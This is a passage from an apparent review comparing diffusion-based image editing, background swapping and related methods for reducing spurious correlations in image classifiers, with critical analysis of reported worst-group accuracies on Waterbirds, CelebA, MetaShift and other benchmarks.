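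|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,412 | 924 (38%) | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 14,000 | 8,308 (59%) | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MetaShift | 800 | 433 (54%) | 80.6% | 81.2% |

The paper gives 120,000 edits for CelebA's non-blond class, but another of its tables gives 12,000, the figure used here. Removing the damaged edits evidently helped more than losing some good ones hurt, although the gain on MetaShift is only one or two test images. The researchers found real failures among the pruned images. Many MetaShift dogs were tiny or missing from the photograph, and some people in CelebA were bald or wore hats, which left no hair to repaint. The researchers do not report how many of the pruned Waterbirds edits showed an intact waterbird.

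### How strong are DDB's results?

The next table compares DDB's worst-group accuracy with that of DFR and DaC, which use no generative model. DaC, by Fahimeh Hosseini Noohdani and others, recombines pieces of the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
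| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues claim better worst-group accuracy than existing methods across benchmarks, but their method, DDB, only matches DFR on Waterbirds and scores below it on CelebA. Its lead on MetaShift is less certain than it looks because the test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, so an accuracy of 81% on one group has a margin of error of about 5 points.

The Waterbirds figure also depends on the number of images used to learn the word. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without a learned word, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with a word learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 images. There is no obvious reason why 30 images would work so much better than 20 or 40, so about 90% may be a fairer estimate of DDB's accuracy. A 2026 comparison by a competing group, described below, lists DDB at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift.

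DDB needs no group labels for the training set, but the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels there. On Waterbirds, its rule of picking low-loss images selected essentially every waterbird, including the 56 on land, so it did not separate majority from minority images in that class. Among CelebA's non-blond people, men and women are about equally common, and 5,125 of the 12,000 images that DDB picked as "majority" came from the minority group.

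### One object in many scenes

DDB and the methods in earlier sections add new pictures to the training set and rely on the network learning from them to ignore the background. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) argue in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* that this is not enough, because a network can fit the new pictures and still represent the background. They therefore train the network explicitly to give the same object similar features in different scenes.

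Their masks protect the object. Grounding DINO, a detector prompted with an object's name, finds the bird, and the segmentation model SAM outlines it. FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model from Black Forest Labs, then paints four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, these are an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor. The program pastes the original bird back in at the end, using a slightly shrunken mask with blurred edges, and discards pictures in which the detector no longer finds a bird.

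The next stage uses no class labels. For each bird in a batch of $B$ birds, the program picks two of its four variants, applies light augmentation, and passes them through a ResNet-50 and a small extra network to get two vectors. The loss for a vector $z_m$, whose partner is $z_{p(m)}$, is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n\neq m}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

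Here sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.2, and the sum runs over the other $2B-1$ vectors in the batch. The loss falls when the vectors for the two pictures of one bird are close together and far from all the others. A network that represented the lake would place a gull on a lake near every other bird on a lake, so its loss would be high.

After ten passes through the data, Yadav and colleagues replace the small extra network with a classification layer and fine-tune with group labels. They weight all groups equally for two warm-up passes, then switch to Group DRO for four. They train the early layers at a tenth of the normal learning rate so that these layers keep what they learned in the earlier stage.

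The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 74.9 ± 1.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 87.3 ± 3.9% |
| DaC | 92.4 ± 0.4% | 78.3 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 3.2% |
| Cross-variant method | 92.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 2.2% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

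The method scores highest on all three data sets, but it leads the next best by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++.

### Images, training scheme or group labels?

On Waterbirds, the method gains 21.7 points over ordinary training. Group DRO alone, with the same group labels and no generated images, gains 20.8 points. The 0.9-point difference is within the variation between Group DRO runs.

The ablations on Waterbirds suggest the same. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the contrastive stage and ran Group DRO directly on the generated images, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, 2 points lower than with Group DRO on real photographs. The contrastive stage added 2.9 points. Removing the warm-up lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and using one learning rate for all layers lowered it by 6.7, so both mattered more than the contrastive stage. The researchers take the 89.6% as evidence that generated images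 alone are insufficient. It could equally mean that generated images add little on Waterbirds once a method has group labels, since the training set contains examples of every group.

The shares above are approximate because Group DRO's 91.6% may come from a different schedule and the paper lacks two runs that would settle the matter. One would use the same schedule on real photographs only, and the other would use the generated images without group labels.

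The generated images may also have the wrong group labels. According to the paper, the prompt determines a generated image's group, so a waterbird painted into a forest counts as a waterbird on land. That would raise this group from 56 images to about 2,200. But the count given in the paper is 280, five times 56, as if each variant had kept the group of its source photograph. If the training code did the same, Group DRO would have put its extra weight on the wrong images, which might explain why the generated images didn't help.

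On MetaShift, most of the gain probably comes from the generated images. All the training cats are on sofas or beds and all the dogs are near benches or bikes, so no group breaks the correlation, and Group DRO reached only 67.1%. DDB, which used generated images without Group DRO, reached 81.2% in its own paper, almost the same as the cross-variant method's 81.7%. The test photographs show cats and dogs on shelves, a context that neither method generated, so the gain does not come from copying the test scenes.

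The NICO++ training set has little spurious correlation to break, because foxes and wolves both appear in all four contexts (grass, outdoor, rock and water) in fairly similar numbers. The test instead uses autumn scenes and dim light, which Yadav and colleagues deliberately kept out of their prompts. Their method improves on Group DRO by 11 points, but DFR matches it without generating any images. The smallest test group has 113 foxes, which adds a margin of error of about 6 points to the variation between runs.

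### Floating skis

Pasting an object back into a new scene works for birds partly because Waterbirds is itself made of cut-outs on unrelated scenery, so an implausible training picture looks much like a test picture. In ordinary photographs, however, objects touch and support each other. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skis, which nearly always appear with a person. If an inpainting model removes the skier, the skis are left floating, as is a wine glass when the person holding it is removed. The mask keeps the object's pixels in place, and in these cases their position made sense only with the person there.

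Their method, DecoupleGen, uses masks to learn words instead of to freeze pixels. For every photograph it fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to rebuild that one picture from a prompt such as "a photo of [handbag word] and [person word] and [background word]". The loss for the word $V_m$, which belongs to the region with mask $M_m$, has two terms:

$$\big\|(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,V_m))\odot M_m\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|A_m - M_m\big\|^2$$

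The first term trains the word to reproduce its own region, and the second pushes the word's cross-attention map $A_m$ to match the region's outline.

To get a handbag without a person, the program then prompts "a photo of handbag at [background word]". The model draws a new handbag based on its general training and can put it on a chair or the floor, while the learned word keeps the scene close to the original photograph. Finally, a segmentation model checks that the picture contains a handbag and no person.

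Liang and colleagues tested this on COCO, where a photograph can have many labels. They report mean average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. For 20 context-dependent objects, the table separates pictures of the object without its usual companion from pictures of the two together.

| Training | Without the companion | With the companion |
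|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.1 | 64.8 |
| Higher loss weight on objects without the companion | 28.2 | 59.9 |
| Deleting photographs that show both | 28.1 | 60.1 |
| 18,000 inpainted images | 25.3 | 64.8 |
| 18,000 DecoupleGen images | 27.2 | 65.6 |
| 96,000 DecoupleGen images | 29.5 | 66.4 |

With equal numbers of images, DecoupleGen gained about 3 points on the hard pictures, while inpainting gained about 1. Reweighting and deleting photographs each did slightly better on the hard pictures than adding 18,000 DecoupleGen images, but both lost about 5 points on the common pictures. The segmentation check accounts for nearly half of DecoupleGen's gain, since the score was 25.7 without it.

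On PASCAL, inpainting scored 57.7, almost the same as ordinary training (57.6). DecoupleGen reached 61.5 with 2,000 images, and deleting the photographs that show both objects also reached 61.5. With 8,000 images, DecoupleGen reached 64.3, higher than reweighting at 63.0.

A classifier can become more accurate without relying less on context. Liang and colleagues also computed a bias score, the ratio of a classifier's confidence in an object with its usual companion to its confidence without it. DecoupleGen improved this ratio for only 3 of 14 classes, because accuracy rose on images both with and without the companion. The new images also introduced new companions. Wine glasses shown without a person often stood on a dining table, and the generator tended to add a spoon to a cup even when the instructions didn't call for one.

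NICO, a data set of single objects in named contexts, has fewer interactions to get wrong. DecoupleGen raised worst-group accuracy there from 35.0% to 49.2%, but a method that generates whole images, guided by a classifier's uncertainty, also reached 49.2%. That makes DecoupleGen's computation harder to justify, since it fine-tunes the diffusion model separately for every photograph. It also fails on objects as small as a remote control, because the mask covers too little of the image to learn the word that represents the object.

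### Generating the whole picture

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, do not use masks. When they asked plain Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land, more than half of the pictures contained water, even with "water" as a negative prompt. So they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each group, which requires a group label for every training image.

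The researchers compared three ways of adapting the diffusion model to each group. LoRA adjusts the model through a small set of added weights. DreamBooth also ties the group to a special token. The clustered version of DreamBooth first sorts each group into similar-looking subsets and trains one model per subset. The researchers generated 5,000 images per group with each method and kept the best 75% by CLIP score. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images alone, then refitted its last layer on the real, biased training set.

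They also tested a severe version of each data set, in which 99.9% of the training images follow the correlation. In a set the size of Waterbirds, only about five images break it, so the models for the minority groups had to start from majority images and a changed prompt. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
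| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| LoRA | 86.5% | 61.5% | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

On the standard data sets, generating whole pictures works slightly worse than Group DRO, and on Waterbirds it falls 3 to 4 points short of the best figures for DDB and the cross-variant method. When the training data contain almost no exceptions to the spurious correlation, Group DRO's performance collapses, while the generated pictures keep most of their benefit. When Basu and colleagues trained the network on clustered DreamBooth pictures before applying Group DRO, its result on the severe version of Waterbirds rose from 23.5% to 81.8%. There are no results for masked methods in this setting,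 where preserving the real object might help most.

Fine-tuning did not always help. On the severe version of UTKFace, a face data set in which age misleads a gender classifier, plain Stable Diffusion scored 67.8%, compared with 60.5% for clustered DreamBooth. Many of DreamBooth's pictures of girls were greyscale, showed boys or were unrelated to the data set.

Basu and colleagues got much higher worst-group accuracy by training on synthetic pictures first and real ones afterwards. Mixing the two in a single stage lowered it from 88.1% to between 78% and 79% on Waterbirds, and from 84.1% to below 49% on CelebA. They suspect that a mismatch between real and generated pictures caused the drop. When the rare groups consist mostly of edited pictures, the generator's style or a visible mask edge can become a new spurious cue. Roder and Schweighofer, who swap backgrounds, use separate mask thresholds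 for objects and backgrounds to limit such traces.

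## Do generated backgrounds beat simpler remedies?

Background swapping reuses scenery already in the training set instead of generating it. The Waterbirds training set has forests behind landbirds and lakes behind waterbirds, so pasting a cut-out gull onto a landbird's forest produces a waterbird on land. This fills the same missing groups as diffusion editing, which makes it a direct alternative. The best evidence on how well it works comes from AutoBackSwap, a method that Roder and Schweighofer published in June 2026 and compared with plain augmentation and retraining methods under the same conditions.

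### How AutoBackSwap works

1. A person marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird in 287 training images, about 6% of the set. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids to find the bird in the remaining images.
3. The program cuts out each bird, and AOT-GAN fills the hole it leaves. AOT-GAN is a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator that produces its output in a single pass instead of dozens of denoising steps.
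4. During training, the program picks a bird at random, rotates, resizes and shifts it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen scene. The label goes with the bird.

The program does not need to know which scenes show water. It picks one of the two classes at random and then a scene from that class's photographs. Since 95% of the waterbirds' scenes are water and 5% of the landbirds' scenes are, the chance that any given bird ends up on water is

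$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

The scene therefore no longer predicts the label. Using the true context of every image raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.8 points.

The strongest competitor also uses masks. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two extra images from each photograph. One keeps the bird, replaces the scene and keeps the label. The other keeps the scene, removes the bird and fills the hole. (They call this second image a counterfactual, although here the label is meant to become false.) On the image without the bird, the loss is

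$$-\log\big(1 - f_y(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $f_y(\tilde x)$ is the probability that the network still gives to the old label. A network that is 95% sure that an empty lake is a waterbird has a loss of 3.0, and one that is 50% sure has a loss of 0.7.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy over five runs. For the last column, Roder and Schweighofer deleted both minority groups from the training set.

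| Method | All four groups in training | Minority groups deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 ± 3.3% | 33.4 ± 4.4% |
| Heavy plain augmentation | 74.3 ± 2.3% | 15.9 ± 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 82.2 ± 1.6% | 27.6 ± 3.8% |
| DFR | 90.7 ± 0.8% | 15.1 ± 1.9% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 ± 2.3% | 79.1 ± 3.2% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 ± 0.9% | 92.2 ± 0.4% |

AutoBackSwap leads in both settings, by 2.3 points in the first and 13.1 in the second. Without minority images, only the two methods that use masks do better than guessing.

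DFR's 15.1% is a little misleading. The standard validation set has 599 minority birds, enough to build the balanced set DFR needs, so the low score suggests DFR had no access to them here. A network trained without minority birds still has features for the bird itself, so DFR would probably score much higher with a few hundred group-labelled photographs of minority birds.

The result for heavy augmentation, which combines Mixup, CutMix and colour changes, surprised Roder and Schweighofer, who suspect that this augmentation reinforces the reliance on backgrounds. The result also seems to contradict earlier findings that RandAugment helped the minority groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests and that CutMix with stronger crops helped Popp and colleagues' students.

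A possible explanation is that Mixup and CutMix blend labels as well as images. If CutMix pastes a rectangle of lake from a waterbird photograph into a landbird photograph, the label moves towards "waterbird" even if the rectangle contains no part of the bird. RandAugment doesn't mix images, and a teacher network supplied the labels in Popp and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a vision transformer (ViT). Without minority images, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% and Chang and colleagues' method 45.5%. The 44-point gap probably overstates AutoBackSwap's advantage, because the researchers used a general recipe to carry the settings over from the ResNet-50 and did not retune them.

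AutoBackSwap trains without group labels, but Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods by hand using both average and worst-group accuracy on validation data. They tuned the methods with the minority groups present and reused the same settings when those groups were absent.

### How good does the filling have to be?

A diffusion model's main advantage over pasting is that it can produce a realistic, complete scene. To see how much realism matters, Roder and Schweighofer replaced AOT-GAN with cruder ways of filling the hole. Using the average pixel value of the remaining background, or scrambled pixels from that background, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Constant grey and random noise did somewhat worse.

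On Waterbirds, almost all of the benefit comes from separating the birds from their usual scenes. A researcher with object masks and a training set that already shows every relevant scene behind some class has little reason to expect a more realistic generator to help much.

The experiment provides less evidence about fully generated scenery, because no version used a diffusion model or a scene generated from scratch. In every version, the fill covered only the patch where the old bird had been, and the rest of the scene was the original photograph. Swapping also cannot produce a scene that no training image contains. If every photograph was taken in daylight, AutoBackSwap has no night sky to paste behind the gull, but a diffusion model can still generate one.

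The quality of the fill mattered more in Chang and colleagues' own experiments. With ordinary training, combined accuracy on the two minority groups of Waterbirds was 76.1%. Adding images with the bird removed raised it to 85.6% when a GAN filled the hole and to 81.9% when the fill was grey, but lowered it to 71.7% when the fill was shuffled pixels.

The difference probably comes from the labels. In Chang and colleagues' method, every image with a filled hole is labeled "not this bird", so a network can learn to detect the fill instead of the bird's absence. In AutoBackSwap, filled scenes appear behind both classes equally often, so a visible fill does not help predict the label. Visible traces of generation are harmful mainly when they are more common in one class than another, which can happen when a method generates images only for the missing groups.

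The detector's mistakes matter more than what fills the background. AutoBackSwap still worked when the masks included some background around the bird, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they left out parts of the bird. Grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares were also too coarse.

### A test built by pasting

Waterbirds favours background swapping because its test images are pasted composites too. AutoBackSwap in effect recreates the benchmark's construction without the correlation.

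Chang and colleagues avoided this kind of advantage in another experiment, on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They used test images whose backgrounds came from photographs of other classes, and left their own background swapping out of the comparison because it makes images the same way. Replacing the background with shuffled pixels, which look like no real scene, still raised accuracy from 51.5% to 57.1% on images with a background from a random other class, and from 82.0% to 83.5% on the original photographs.

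Waterbirds also leaves little room to improve on the best scores. When Kirichenko and colleagues spread the birds evenly over land and water, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. A method that scores 92% or 93% has therefore gained about as much as it can from removing the correlation, and any further gain probably comes from recognising birds better. Small differences between scores at this level could also be due to chance. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, it has 642 test images, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

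Roder and Schweighofer's other tests use synthetic images. In the three harder settings of Spawrious, two dog breeds share one pair of scenes in training, the other two breeds share another pair, and the test swaps the pairs. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 92.6%, from 50.7% to 78.0% and from 51.3% to 64.3%. In the easiest of the other three settings, where some training images already break the correlation, it scored 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

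The third data set, Spurious Vehicles, contains pictures of four types of vehicle in four kinds of surroundings, all generated with the diffusion model FLUX.1-schnell. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 87.2% with AutoBackSwap and 90.1% with AutoBackSwap using exact masks. These are large gains, but objects in generated pictures tend to be clearly visible and centred, which makes them easy to cut out.

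### Natural photographs

A fair test would run diffusion editing and background swapping on the same natural photographs, with the same masks and the same network. Chang and colleagues ran a partial version in 2021, using a GAN instead of a diffusion model. They used Caltech Camera Traps, which has 57,868 photographs of 15 kinds of animal taken by automatic cameras at 20 places, and tested on places not in the training set. They measured AUC, roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a picture of the right animal above a picture of another, so guessing scores about 50%.

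| Training | AUC at new places |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.2 ± 1.2% |
| Animal removed, hole filled by a GAN | 70.1 ± 2.1% |
| Animal kept, background swapped | 70.8 ± 0.9% |
| Penalty for relying on pixels outside the animal's box | 72.2 ± 1.1% |
| Same penalty, plus animal removed and hole tiled with background | 74.0 ± 1.0% |

Neither the GAN nor the swapping made a measurable difference. The two rows are also not a direct comparison of generated and pasted scenery, because one method removes the animal and the other keeps it. Both versions were rough, too. The GAN was trained on ImageNet, with no camera-trap pictures, and the swapped background was a tiled rectangle from another photograph.

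The result may still show a limit of swapping backgrounds. A new camera site has its own vegetation, lighting and viewing distance, and recombining the old sites does not supply these. ALIA improved results on iWildCam, a similar collection, by taking its prompts from empty frames at the test locations. But anyone who has those frames could also paste the animals onto them. Dunlap and colleagues compared ALIA with plain augmentation and text-to-image generation, but did not test this simpler alternative.

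MetaShift allows a comparison between papers. *Decompose-and-Compose*, by Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, presents DaC, a pasting method that needs neither masks nor a generative model.

1. It takes images that an ordinarily trained network classifies easily and computes which pixels mattered most for the answer.
2. It hides the least important pixels first, then more and more, and stops where the loss starts to rise steeply. What is still visible should be the region that the network relies on.
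3. It pastes that region onto an image of another class, from which it has cut the corresponding region, and fills any gaps with the average colour of the batch.
4. It retrains only the network's last layer on the original and combined images.

A network may rely on the object or the context. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues try both assumptions and keep the one that gives the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, they kept the assumption that the network relies on the object.

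The next table compares DaC with three diffusion methods on MetaShift. Each gain is the difference from the ordinary training result reported in the same paper.

| Method | Ordinary training | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaC (pasting) | 61.3% | 78.3% | 17.0 |
| SAGE | 64.2% | 79.1% | 14.9 |
| DDB | 67.0% | 81.2% | 14.2 |
| Cross-variant method | 61.3% | 81.7% | 20.4 |

All three diffusion methods score higher than DaC, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. However, DDB and SAGE started from better networks, and DaC improved on its starting network more than either of them did. The cross-variant method has the largest gain, but it uses group labels in training and DaC does not. The smaller test group has 201 images, so a 3-point lead is about six images. These results are weak evidence that generation helps on natural photographs, and they don't show that it is necessary.

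The clearest evidence for generation comes from CelebA, where DDB scored 85.8% and DaC 81.9%. Blond hair in these portraits tends to be longer and wavier than other hair. Pasting it onto another face keeps its length and waves, whereas a diffusion model can draw short, straight blond hair. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues acknowledge that DaC was not designed for correlations within the object itself rather than its context.

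Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tried DDB on photographs of cockroaches and bees from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong. Accuracy rose from 43.3% with ordinary training to 62.6% with DDB. They compared DDB with no other method on these photographs, so the results don't show how much pasting would have improved accuracy.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

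Most papers on spurious correlations compare their results with numbers copied from earlier papers. This table lists results on standard Waterbirds. "Settings" means the researchers used group labels only to choose training settings.

| Method | Reported by | Backbone | Group labels used for | Minority images in training | Ordinary training, same paper | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
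| Group DRO | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Training, settings | Yes | 70.8% | 91.4% |
| Group DRO | Luo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Training, settings | Yes | 73.2% | 89.9% |
| Group DRO | Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 | Training, settings | Yes | 74.9% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | Roder and Schweighofer | ViT | Training, settings | Yes | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| DFR | Luo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Last layer, settings | Yes | 73.2% | 92.9% |
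| DFR | Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 | Last layer, settings | Yes | 74.9% | 90.7% |
| DFR | Roder and Schweighofer | ViT | Last layer, settings | Yes | 63.1% | 87.7% |
| DaC | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Settings | Yes | 70.8% | 92.3% |
| DDB | Yazdan Parast and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Settings | Yes | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Cross-variant method | Yadav and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Training | Yes | 70.8% | 92.5% |
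| Clustered DreamBooth | Basu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Training | Yes | 63.7% | 88.1% |
| SAGE | Luo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | None | Yes | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 | Settings | Yes | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| AutoBackSwap | Roder and Schweighofer | ViT | Settings | Yes | 63.1% | 90.8% |
| AutoBackSwap | Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 | Settings | No | 33.4% | 92.2% |
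| AutoBackSwap | Roder and Schweighofer | ViT | Settings | No | 21.4% | 89.8% |

Group DRO is the clearest example of how scores for the same method vary between papers. With the same type of network and the same data set, it scores 91.4%, 89.9% or 82.2% depending on the paper. The 7.7-point gap between the last two is much larger than the gains many papers claim on Waterbirds. SAGE beat the best competitor without group labels by 0.8 points, AutoBackSwap beat DFR by 2.3, and DDB and the cross-variant method each beat their closest rival by 0.1.

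Luo and colleagues took their baseline scores for Waterbirds from earlier papers, whereas Roder and Schweighofer reran the methods. They stopped training when overall accuracy on the validation set was highest, while most other researchers choose the point with the highest worst-group accuracy. Stopping on overall accuracy should particularly hurt Group DRO, which works only with strong regularisation or with training stopped at the right time.

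The rerun is fairer to people who have no group-labelled validation data. Like any comparison run by the inventors of one of the methods, it may favour the method they know best, though Roder and Schweighofer report trying a comparable number of settings for each.

Small details of the procedure can matter as much as the method. Luo and colleagues list DFR at 88.3% on CelebA in their main comparison, but it reached only 62.8% in their own run. That run omitted the original recipe's averaging over several random balanced subsets and its penalty that keeps most of the last layer's weights at zero. Chang and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic, normally used to save time and memory, was crucial for good results on Waterbirds.

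The group-label column also leaves out some kinds of help. Yadav and colleagues wrote two water prompts and two land prompts for Waterbirds to target its known correlation, so their method depends on someone knowing which contexts mislead the network. AutoBackSwap relies on 287 marked grids, and DDB relies on a segmentation model that recognises birds by name.

Few diffusion results can be compared with AutoBackSwap's 92.2% in the setting without minority images. Clustered DreamBooth scored 84.2% on a version of Waterbirds with almost no minority images. ALIA's reduced Waterbirds set has none, but it has only a quarter as many training images as AutoBackSwap used, and ALIA reports class-balanced accuracy.

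### What does editing cost?

Diffusion models take longer per image than a GAN, but the total time for these benchmarks is modest. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report how long DDB took on a single A100 GPU, including masking the objects and scoring the results.

| Data set | Edits made | Time | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 800 | 0.5 hours | 2.3 seconds |
| Waterbirds | 2,412 | 1 hour | 1.5 seconds |
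| CelebA | 14,000 | 5 hours | 1.3 seconds |

These times don't include learning the new word for each class. ALIA's edits took between two and seven hours per data set. SAGE's longest step is probably fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for 100 passes through the training set on two RTX 4090 GPUs, but Luo and colleagues don't report how long it took.

On a data set the size of Waterbirds, computing time is hardly a reason to avoid diffusion. DDB needs an hour of computing there, less than the four hours AutoBackSwap's annotator spent marking birds. (On the synthetic data sets, Roder and Schweighofer derived the grids from SAM 3, a large segmentation model, and they point out that anyone who already has full masks doesn't need the detector.) Computing time matters more on larger data sets. At 1.5 seconds per image, making one edited version of each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would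 take about three weeks on one A100, while pasting takes almost no time once the masks exist.

DFR takes less compute than either, and if a balanced set of real photographs is available, it reaches 90.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, close to the best results for any method in the table.

### Large models without further training

The simplest alternative is to skip the training and use a large pretrained model as the classifier. Roder and Schweighofer tested three. CLIP picks the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. SAM 3 searches the image for each class name, and the class with the larger outlined area becomes the prediction. Qwen3-VL is prompted to ignore the background.

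| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Spawrious, worst group (six settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% | 79.6% to 92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51.2% to 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% | 72.8% to 85.7% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% to 92.6% |

On Waterbirds, all three do worse than ordinary training on the standard set, although Qwen3-VL does far better than ordinary training on a set without minority images. Its score dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background. On Spawrious, CLIP beat AutoBackSwap in three of the six settings, once by almost 18 points. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the large models' training data.

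CLIP's low score on Waterbirds may be due more to the class names than to the images. "Landbird" is an unusual term, and a model that has rarely seen it in captions may match "land" to the background instead of the bird. Popp and colleagues' CLIP teacher, which used species names, reached 93.8% on the worst group of SpuCo Birds.
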